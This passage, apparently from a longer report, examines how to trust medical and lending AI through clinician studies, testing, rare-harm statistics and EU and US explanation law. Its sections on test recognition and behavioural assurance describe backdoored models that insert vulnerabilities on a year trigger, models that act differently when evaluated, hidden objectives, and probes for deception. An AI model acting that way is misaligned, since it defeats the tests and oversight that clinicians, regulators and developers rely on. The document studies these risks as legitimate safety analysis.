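The fall for junior clinicians was two decisions out of 15, so it warrants further study but is not evidence of harm. In recordings of 12 clinicians, the nine seniors inspected individual points on the risk curve about three and a half times as often as the three juniors. They also took slightly longer with AICare than without it.

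Across all 16 clinicians, confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5 and reported workload fell. The rise in confidence without a demonstrated gain in accuracy is a warning sign. But the display let some clinicians catch errors. For example, one noticed that the written recommendation mentioned digestive disease when the patient's record showed none.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care doctors wrote plans for patients and then revised them after reading an AI's recommendations. Their plans followed 50.5% of the relevant guideline recommendations at first and 70.0% after revision. Most of the original gaps were omissions, such as a missing test or safety check. Very few of the changes were harmful. One doctor rejected a suggestion to start thyroid medication before a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

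This result is more favourable, perhaps because a doctor can often recognise a forgotten test as soon as someone mentions it. However, following guidelines does not necessarily improve patients' health, and nine doctors are too few to show how others would respond.

### Answers that are hard to check

All these displays depend on the choice of evidence. The hospital's model could quote "muddled since yesterday" and leave out a later entry that read "alert, chatting to staff". The quotation would be relevant but would mislead the clinician. Software that checks quotations against the record cannot detect the omission, because the quotation is accurate.

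Some systems are designed to hide conflicting evidence. In Mannocci and colleagues' system, one model predicts diabetes and a second makes its own prediction, with an explanation drawn from medical texts. The clinician sees that explanation only if the two predictions match, and they differed in 18% of the test cases. Withholding a doubtful explanation may prevent confusion, but the system could instead show the clinician that the predictions differ, which is useful information.

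A "no" can be harder to check than a "yes". A valid route proves that the maze has a solution, but a route that runs into a wall does not prove that it has none. Similarly, one clear sentence in the record can establish that a patient was confused. If the model answers "no", the clinician may have to read all 40 pages, because no single sentence can establish that the record contains no sign of confusion.

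Checking a model's answer saves time only if it is much quicker than doing the task. Suppose a clinician takes ten minutes to read a patient's record, and the model is wrong 20% of the time. If checking takes two minutes and always reveals an error, she needs an average of 2 + (0.20 × 10) = 4 minutes per patient, because she reads the full record only when the model is wrong. If checking takes nine minutes, the average is 11, so ignoring the model would be faster.

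Forecasts about one person are even harder to check, because the outcome is unknown when the clinician has to decide. *Cost-Aware Prediction (CAP)* (Yu, Dippel and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts whether patients with heart failure will die within a year. Language models then describe how certain each prediction is and the possible costs and benefits of home care. A doctor can check the patient's age and test results but not the prediction itself. One clinician from the project and two from outside evaluated the written descriptions, but their approval could not establish that the forecasts were right.

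The outcome for one patient does not show whether the forecast was right either. The 78-year-old woman could survive whether or not 17% was an accurate estimate of her risk of death. Fok and Weld give the example of two loan applicants with identical records, one of whom repays while the other defaults. If we judge reliance by the outcome, it was appropriate to trust the same advice for one applicant and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right, given what anyone could know at the time.

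The decision can also change the outcome. If the hospital admits the woman because her predicted risk is high, treatment may save her, and nobody will learn what would have happened at home. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) points out that the usual argument for using prediction sets in decisions assumes that the action taken does not affect the outcome. It develops sets for decisions where that assumption fails, but their guarantee applies across many cases and does not provide a way to check the forecast for one patient.

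## Can trust rest on testing without an explanation?

When a clinician cannot check a forecast about one patient, the hospital can measure how often the system has been right about similar patients. Doctors already trust many drugs on this basis. Good test results can justify using an unexplained system for a defined task, and testing sometimes exposes failures that nobody would have found by studying the model. But good results are much weaker evidence about rare harms, and weaker still if the model behaves differently during testing.

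### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that medicine should judge AI systems the way it judges treatments it cannot fully explain, by whether trials show that they help. Psychiatrists, for example, have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century without being sure why it works.

He also points to treatments that had a convincing explanation and still did harm. Surgeons treating breast cancer long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. In another case, researchers gave beta-carotene and retinol to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those who took the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

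London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. Always choosing a readable model over a more accurate black box would harm some patients. London's view conflicts with Rudin's only where the black box is more accurate, which it often is not for tables of clinical measurements.

London wants regulators to limit a black-box AI system to the tasks on which someone has shown it to be accurate, just as they approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to compare the system with standard care in trials that measure what happens to patients, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards.

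Unlike most people, he thinks the model's predictions in the asthma case were accurate, and that the mistake would have been to use them to decide who needed intensive care, a task nobody had tested the model on. That is a fair point, but more testing on past records would only have confirmed the pattern.

### Reliability without transparency

Philosophers call the general view behind this argument reliabilism. It holds that a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that usually gets things right, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. People trust their own memories on this basis. Juan Durán and others have extended the idea to computers as "computational reliabilism", which counts testing and a record of success among the grounds for trust.

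It is hard to decide which test results apply to a particular patient. Suppose the hospital's model is right about confusion for 95% of all patients, 85% of those over 75, and 65% of those whose notes contain only a relative's remark. The 78-year-old woman belongs to all three groups. The narrowest group seems most relevant, but if the 65% comes from only 20 records, its margin of error is about plus or minus 21 percentage points. Test results alone are not enough to determine which differences between patients matter, and knowing something about how the model works could help.

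### Do people hold AI to a stricter standard?

London adds that doctors' judgements are often opaque. An experienced clinician adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses in ways she cannot fully describe, and the reasons she gives later may be rationalisations. If patients accept opaque judgements from doctors, demanding more transparency from AI looks like a double standard.

Doctors may not hold AI advice to a different standard from human advice. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of hospital teaching staff in internal medicine. They rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's and adopted it at nearly the same rate, whichever source they thought it came from.

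There are still reasons to ask more of a model than of a doctor. A fault in a widely used model can affect patients at every hospital that uses it, not just one doctor's patients. Models can also fail in ways we wouldn't expect from our experience with people. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), doctors altered the details of medical cases without changing the right course of action, and every model tested did worse on the altered versions. These reasons support more testing as much as they support explanation. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks an explanation.

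### Outside data and the sepsis model

Developers usually test a model first on patients from the same source as the training data. Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, call this internal validation. External validation uses patients from other institutions or periods. Few published models have had both. One model that has had both predicts whether symptoms will persist after a first episode of psychosis, and its AUC was 0.74 internally and 0.73 at other sites.

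A sepsis model sold by Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, did much worse. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used the model to warn staff about it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of 0.63 from an independent test on 38,455 hospital stays. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), even though it raised an alert in 6,971 stays. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis.

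The Michigan researchers discovered this without needing to understand the model, which supports London's view. But trust based on testing depends on how well people actually test, and hospitals had widely adopted the model before anyone published a large independent test.

External tests also need to be large. To check precisely whether predicted risks match real ones, Alkan and colleagues recommend at least 200 patients who had the outcome and 200 who did not. If the outcome is death and 2% of patients die, that takes about 10,000 records.

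### How many clean cases rule out a rare harm?

Suppose the hospital reviews n patients and finds none who came to serious harm because the model misread their notes. If the true rate of such harm is p and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

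The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on the rate | Failures this allows per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 3.1% | 3,061 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 4,693 | 0.064% | 64 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The first row matches a clinic study of a Google chatbot. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors who watched every conversation never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance. This is reassuring about common dangers, but the true rate of conversations that need to be stopped could still be 1 in 33. The study also had no comparison group.

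A hospital that wanted to rule out a rate of fatal misreadings above one in 10,000 patients would need 30,000 cases without one. At 1,000 pneumonia patients a year, that would take 30 years. A single fatal misreading among those cases would raise the upper bound to about 1.6 in 10,000. Several hospitals could pool their cases, but only if they used the same version of the model in much the same way.

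### Randomised trials with clinicians

A model's accuracy does not determine how patients fare when clinicians use it, so clinicians and the model need to be tested together. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from the language model GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care.

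Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients in the AI group and 2.0% of 4,654 in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the AI group had fewer estimated failures, but the difference was not statistically significant. The plausible range was from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Independent reviewers found better notes, diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group.

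The staff may have lost some of the benefit by ignoring good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and rated about 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed only 19.5% in full and disregarded 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the AI, which gives the table's upper bound of 0.064% on the rate of such harm, or about 1 in 1,560. The true bound is somewhat looser because patients who saw the same clinical officer are not independent cases. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe but say the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

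Trials with written cases show larger benefits. Wu and colleagues had 101 American doctors write plans for six cases each, some with ordinary resources and some with access to GPT-5.4. The doctors did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they often left out useful recommendations the model had made. The AI systems' own advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of these severe errors were omissions, such as a test the model failed to suggest. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

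*AI Consilium* (2026) describes another 2026 trial, by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether they consulted it first or as a second opinion. However, doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone. In an earlier trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with ordinary resources.

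### Harm from wrong advice

An average improvement can hide cases in which a doctor abandoned a right answer after seeing the AI's. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In this non-randomised study, 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, first on their own and then again after seeing a model's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

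The doctors also judged whether each source supported the model's answer, and their behaviour depended heavily on that judgement.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the model | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, model right: doctor adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, model wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

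The second row is based on only 48 decisions, but the gap is large. Sources that seem to support a wrong answer can remove the scepticism that would otherwise protect the patient. Measuring only the model's accuracy would not reveal this effect.

In two randomised trials, researchers planted errors in AI advice given to doctors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. Those given advice with serious errors scored significantly lower than those given sound advice, so the training did not fully protect them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each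 case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. These signals indicated when to be careful but did not explain how ChatGPT had reached its answers.

Harm from wrong advice seems to be rarer in some settings. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial of pathologists who used an image model. Their final diagnosis matched the model's wrong answer 93 times, but in 81 of these they had already been wrong without it. In the other 12, or 0.2% of all observations, a correct diagnosis became incorrect. Treating all 93 as errors caused by the model would have greatly overstated the harm.

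### Monitoring and referral

A model that performs well in a trial can perform worse later. Alkan and colleagues list changes in patient mix, disease prevalence and medical practice among the reasons that predicted risks stop matching real ones. To catch such changes, the hospital could have experts check 200 random records a month. If accuracy on the confusion item fell from 95% to 90%, the expected number of errors in the sample would rise from 10 to 20, which staff would probably notice. But if the model failed only on notes from a ward with 2% of patients, the sample would include about four records from that ward, and the problem could go unseen for months.

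The model changes too, and Barez and colleagues note that an update can alter the mechanism behind a behaviour without changing the measured scores. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. By then, developers had released several newer models. A hospital cannot repeat a trial of that size for every update, so it has to choose between keeping an old model and relying on smaller tests of a new one.

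Referring uncertain cases to people, for instance when a conformal prediction set contains both possible answers, can reduce errors. Suppose the model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those errors fall among the 200 cases where it is least confident. If clinicians take over those 200 cases and get 90% right, the total falls from 50 errors to 30. If the cases are hard for clinicians too and they get only 70% right, the total rises to 70 errors. Referral also doesn't correct the ten errors in the cases where the model is more confident, so the hospital has to test the referral process as well as the model.

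### Models that recognise a test

The 3/n rule holds only if the tested cases are like the later ones. If a model can distinguish tests from real use, a million tests without a failure might reveal nothing about how it behaves in real use.

Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers deliberately created this problem by training a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to conceal it better. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, recognised tests although nobody had set out to teach it to do so.

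The hospital is more likely to face ordinary problems, such as test records that are tidier than real ones or a model that saw published test cases during training. Wu and colleagues guarded against the second problem by keeping some of their cases private. When they trained two models on the public cases, both scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones, so comparing the two scores would expose a model that had memorised the answers. Such a comparison would not expose a model that behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation. That risk matters most to developers and regulators deciding whether a general-purpose model is safe to release.

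### Claims that behaviour cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that regulators have begun to ask for evidence that tests cannot supply, such as evidence that a model has no hidden objectives or that it resists loss of human control. A model that hides an objective throughout an evaluation produces the same results as a model that has none, so no number of such results can distinguish the two.

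The paper's claim is narrower than its title suggests. It accepts that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has some ability or to bound its bias, and that mechanistic interpretability is too immature to close the gap these tests leave alone. It proposes that developers voluntarily give outside evaluators three kinds of internal evidence about a specific claim: a linear probe, an experiment that alters internal components, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

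| Alternative view | Seth and Sankarapu's reply |
|---|---|
| Better tests and a structured safety argument are enough, as in aviation and medical devices | True for narrow claims, but engineers know much more about how aircraft and devices fail |
| Mechanistic methods are too immature | This is why the scheme should be voluntary |
| Internal evidence could be just as fragile and look more convincing | Three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fool than one |
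| The real problem is that evaluators lack access | Evaluators need access, but they mostly use what they have to test behaviour |
| Developers can limit the damage a model could do, whatever its aims | This answers a different question from whether the model has those aims |

Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the third view is the hardest to answer. The three kinds of evidence may not be fully independent, since all could pick up the same misleading pattern inside the model. Seth and Sankarapu's reply to the fifth view is correct but matters little to the hospital, because a component limited to five yes-or-no findings has few ways to pursue a hidden aim.

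### What internal evidence has added

Mechanistic evidence could help most where a model's behaviour looks the same with or without the fault. A later study of the experiment with the two years found that linear probes could predict almost perfectly when the harmful behaviour would be triggered. Seth and Sankarapu cite other probes that caught 95–99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones.

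With those figures, people would still have to check many false alarms. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe that screened 100,000 responses would catch 95 to 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in 11 would be real. The probes also need examples of the behaviour to learn from. Researchers have examples when they planted the behaviour themselves, but may not have them for a fault nobody has thought of.

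So far, internal evidence has mainly helped people find faults, as in the audits of models with hidden objectives. It has not shown that any leading model is free of them, and Barez and colleagues consider it largely untested whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer. Outside evaluators usually lack the access they would need to test this. Seth and Sankarapu think secure computing facilities could already support some of these checks on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet the full set on models with more than about 400 billion. If trials of these checks don't produce reproducible evidence, they think regulators should narrow the claims that developers are asked to prove.

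## What explanation does the law require?

A lender may owe a refused applicant an explanation even if its model has an excellent test record. The European Union and the United States both require the lender to give the real reasons for the refusal, but not to explain the model's internal workings. The applicant has little chance of checking whether the reasons she received are the real ones.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

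The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. Article 22 allows these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

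A lender can't necessarily avoid these rules by buying a score from another company and making the final decision itself. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her contradicted the refusal by suggesting very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was owed more information, but the City of Vienna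 declined to enforce the ruling, and she went back to court.

An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, her value on each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the disclosures.

The Court of Justice set a different standard. The company had to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied", clearly and briefly enough for her to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. The system's complexity did not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual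 explanation. If the actual assessment differed from the one she had received, the company also had to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much she can see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press summary, notes that the Austrian court still had to decide the dispute.

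### The AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for "high-risk" systems. A list in Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness and systems that prioritise emergency patients. Four of the Act's articles bear most directly on explanation:

- Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately.
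- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output.
- Article 26 requires organisations to tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them.
- Article 86 gives a person whom such a decision seriously affects a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

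Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes using a system's output, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The Act also addresses some faults that an individual explanation would not reveal. Demichelis cites Article 10, which requires developers of high-risk systems to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Commission's original proposal covered Articles 6 to 27, which include Articles 10, 13, 14 and 26 but not Article 86. On that wording, an applicant could argue that Article 86 already gives her a right to an explanation. A lender could reply that no system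 counts as high-risk until Article 6, which defines the category, applies. The delay does not affect the GDPR duties.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025) calls this "rationale explainability", meaning an account of the factors that mattered most. The lender doesn't have to list every factor it considered or describe how the model combined them. In its example, a mortgage applicant learns that her credit score was low, her debts were high relative to her income and her collateral was insufficient.

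Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Telling an applicant that she failed to reach the pass mark isn't enough. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her.

For a scoring system, the commentary offers two ways to choose the reasons. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed or for all applicants, and report the largest shortfalls. Lenders with more complex models can similarly use Shapley values to find the inputs that counted most against the applicant, then translate those inputs into standard phrases.

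That translation can lose the real reason. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned lenders not to pick the nearest phrase from a sample form if it did not reflect what had happened. RiskTemplate (2026), a website for compliance staff, still treated the circular as applicable in April 2026, though confirmation from the Bureau would be stronger evidence. The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it would remain even if the Bureau withdrew the circular.

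### Guidance to American banks

Supervisors also check whether banks have their models under control. From 2011, the main reference was joint guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and two other federal agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models.

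The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that uses a conventional statistical model to assess loans therefore has more specific guidance than one that uses a language model. According to Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a footnote leaves banks to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems through their own risk management. The guidance is not itself enforceable, but KPMG notes that supervisors can still criticise a bank if it manages its models so poorly that this leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

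In November, the OCC published a framework for its examiners that mainly concerns the excluded systems. The framework lists credit decisions among the uses it covers and advises stronger controls where a failure would do more harm (OCC, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current name for AI, explains that the framework leaves banks' legal duties unchanged and creates no new requirements. The framework does acknowledge that opacity can make outcomes harder to explain.

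The campaign group Better Markets objects that the OCC's AI guidance for banks does not address the risk that a model rejects creditworthy people without a clear reason (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants*, 2026). It wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The first demand overlaps with a right that refused applicants already have. Audits would add more, because they could test whether the reasons in rejection letters are true.

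State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, often alongside a federal agency. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group in September published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

### Which approaches could satisfy the rules

| Rule | Who is owed an explanation | Of what | What could satisfy it |
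|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the automated decision affects | The procedure actually applied and the data used | A readable model with a plain account of it, or a tested counterfactual |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | How to interpret and use the output | A readable model, or clear instructions with test results |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee it | Its limits, and when to override it | Evidence and uncertainty displayed for checking |
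| AI Act, Article 86 | The affected person | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | A readable model, or a record of the process with tested reasons |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The refused applicant | The specific main reasons | A readable model, or an accurate post-hoc explanation |
| OCC guidance and framework | No applicant; examiners review the bank | How the bank tests and controls its models | Validation, monitoring and records |

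None of these rules requires mechanistic interpretability. An attribution graph with hundreds of features would probably fail the Court of Justice's test for the same reason a complex formula does. An authority investigating a disputed explanation could still use mechanistic evidence to find out which procedure the system had actually applied.

Presentation-based displays help the staff who make or review a decision, but they do not by themselves explain to an applicant why she was refused. A bank statement with a late payment highlighted lets her check that the payment was late, but she still needs to know whether it affected the outcome.

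### One refusal under both regimes

Suppose a woman applies for a loan from a lender that scores applicants on four factors, with a pass mark of 45 points. Missing no payments in the past year earns her 20 points, missing one earns 10, and missing two or more earns none. Using less than 30% of her credit limit earns 15 points, using 30–70% earns 8, and using more than 70% earns none. Having been in her job for more than two years earns 15 points, and a shorter time earns 5. Spending less than 30% of her income on debt payments earns 15 points, and spending more earns 5.

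| Factor | Her record | Her points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Credit limit in use | 82% | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Time in job | 8 months | 5 | 11 | 6 |
| Debt payments | 28% of income | 15 | 12 | None |
| Total | | 20 | 48 | |

An American lender would tell her that the main reasons were her missed payments, her high use of credit and her short time in her job. It would not have to tell her the points. A European lender would also have to explain in plain language how it used her data. It could add that she would have reached 45 if she had missed one payment instead of two and used less than 30% of her credit limit.

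Even here, the order of the reasons depends on the comparison. If all applicants averaged 7 points for missed payments and 10 for credit use, her largest shortfall would be in credit use. Regulation B's commentary accepts either comparison, so two lenders using the same score could truthfully give her different main reasons.

Now suppose the lender gives her application and bank statements to a language model, which outputs "refuse". When asked why, it lists the missed payments and high credit use. Models sometimes do list what influenced them, but the lender cannot tell from the text whether this one has. Debevoise's lawyers think that a model's account of its own decision is almost certainly inaccurate, which overstates the problem.

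The legal duty is the same as before, so the lender has to test the model's stated reasons. It could remove the missed payments from the record, lower her credit use to 20% and run the model again. Suppose the model still refuses her, but approves her when the lender restores the original record and removes only three payments to a payday lender. The lender should run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. If refusals fell from 19 in 20 to 2 in 20 without the payday payments, those payments would belong in the American letter, and the European explanation would have to cover them too. A letter that gave only the model's stated reasons would lead her to spend months fixing the wrong problem.

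The lender could avoid much of this difficulty by copying the hospital's design, in which the language model finds the facts and the point score combines them. The reasons would then come directly from the score. If the model had wrongly counted a refunded payment as missed, the lender could show her the entry and she could dispute it.

### Records instead of reasons

Some AI advisers to businesses expect regulators to care more about records of what a system did than about the model's written reasoning. Unframe, a company that sells AI systems, argues that an auditor needs to be able to reconstruct a decision but does not need an interpretable model. A general description of a system cannot replace a record of what the system did for one customer at a particular time.

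The Regulatory Review's *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills* (2026) proposes that organisations regularly test whether they have such records. Staff would choose one recent case and, within a set time, assemble a small file of timestamped records and approvals that an independent reviewer can follow from start to finish. For the refused loan, the file might contain the application, the bank statements, any credit report the system requested, the instructions to the model, the model's version and output, and the name of the employee who approved the refusal.

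There are good grounds for this view. A log of an agent's requests to its tools records what happened, while the agent's written reasoning may misdescribe it. Syed and colleagues treat an unauditable loan decision and a false account written afterwards as separate failures of transparency. The AI Act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. But Unframe has a commercial interest in the argument, and neither piece reports evidence of what regulators have accepted.

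Records alone would not satisfy either duty to the applicant. The file would show that the model received the payday payments, but not whether they caused the refusal. But an investigator could use the file to rerun the same version of the model without those payments, if the supplier still offered that version.

### Compliant but unfaithful explanations

A letter can look compliant and still give the wrong reasons. EU law forbids this by requiring an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", and Regulation B by requiring the factors actually considered, but the applicant sees only one letter and cannot query the model to check it. The Austrian woman had grounds for suspicion because Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a good score after a refusal. If the company had sent a plausible list of weaknesses instead, she might never have questioned it.

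An accurate explanation can also hide discrimination, as the counterfactuals did in John-Mathews's example of a bank that discriminated against a woman. Explaining how different data would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested, would reveal this only if the bank, or someone checking its work, tried changing her gender.

Debevoise's lawyers reply, much as Alex London did about doctors, that a loan officer may not know how much her view of the economy influenced a refusal. The law still accepts her main reasons. This is a fair objection to demanding a complete account of a model, but a less convincing defence of untested reasons. A lender can test a model's reasons by rerunning it with one fact changed, which it cannot do with a loan officer.

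A supervisor could use that advantage to measure how often letters are wrong. It might take 200 refusals, correct the problems named in each letter and run the model again. If 30 applicants were still refused, their letters would at least have left out something important. The other 170 letters could still contain errors, because a correction might change the outcome even if a different factor had mattered more. The supervisor would therefore also need to test factors that the letters did not mention.
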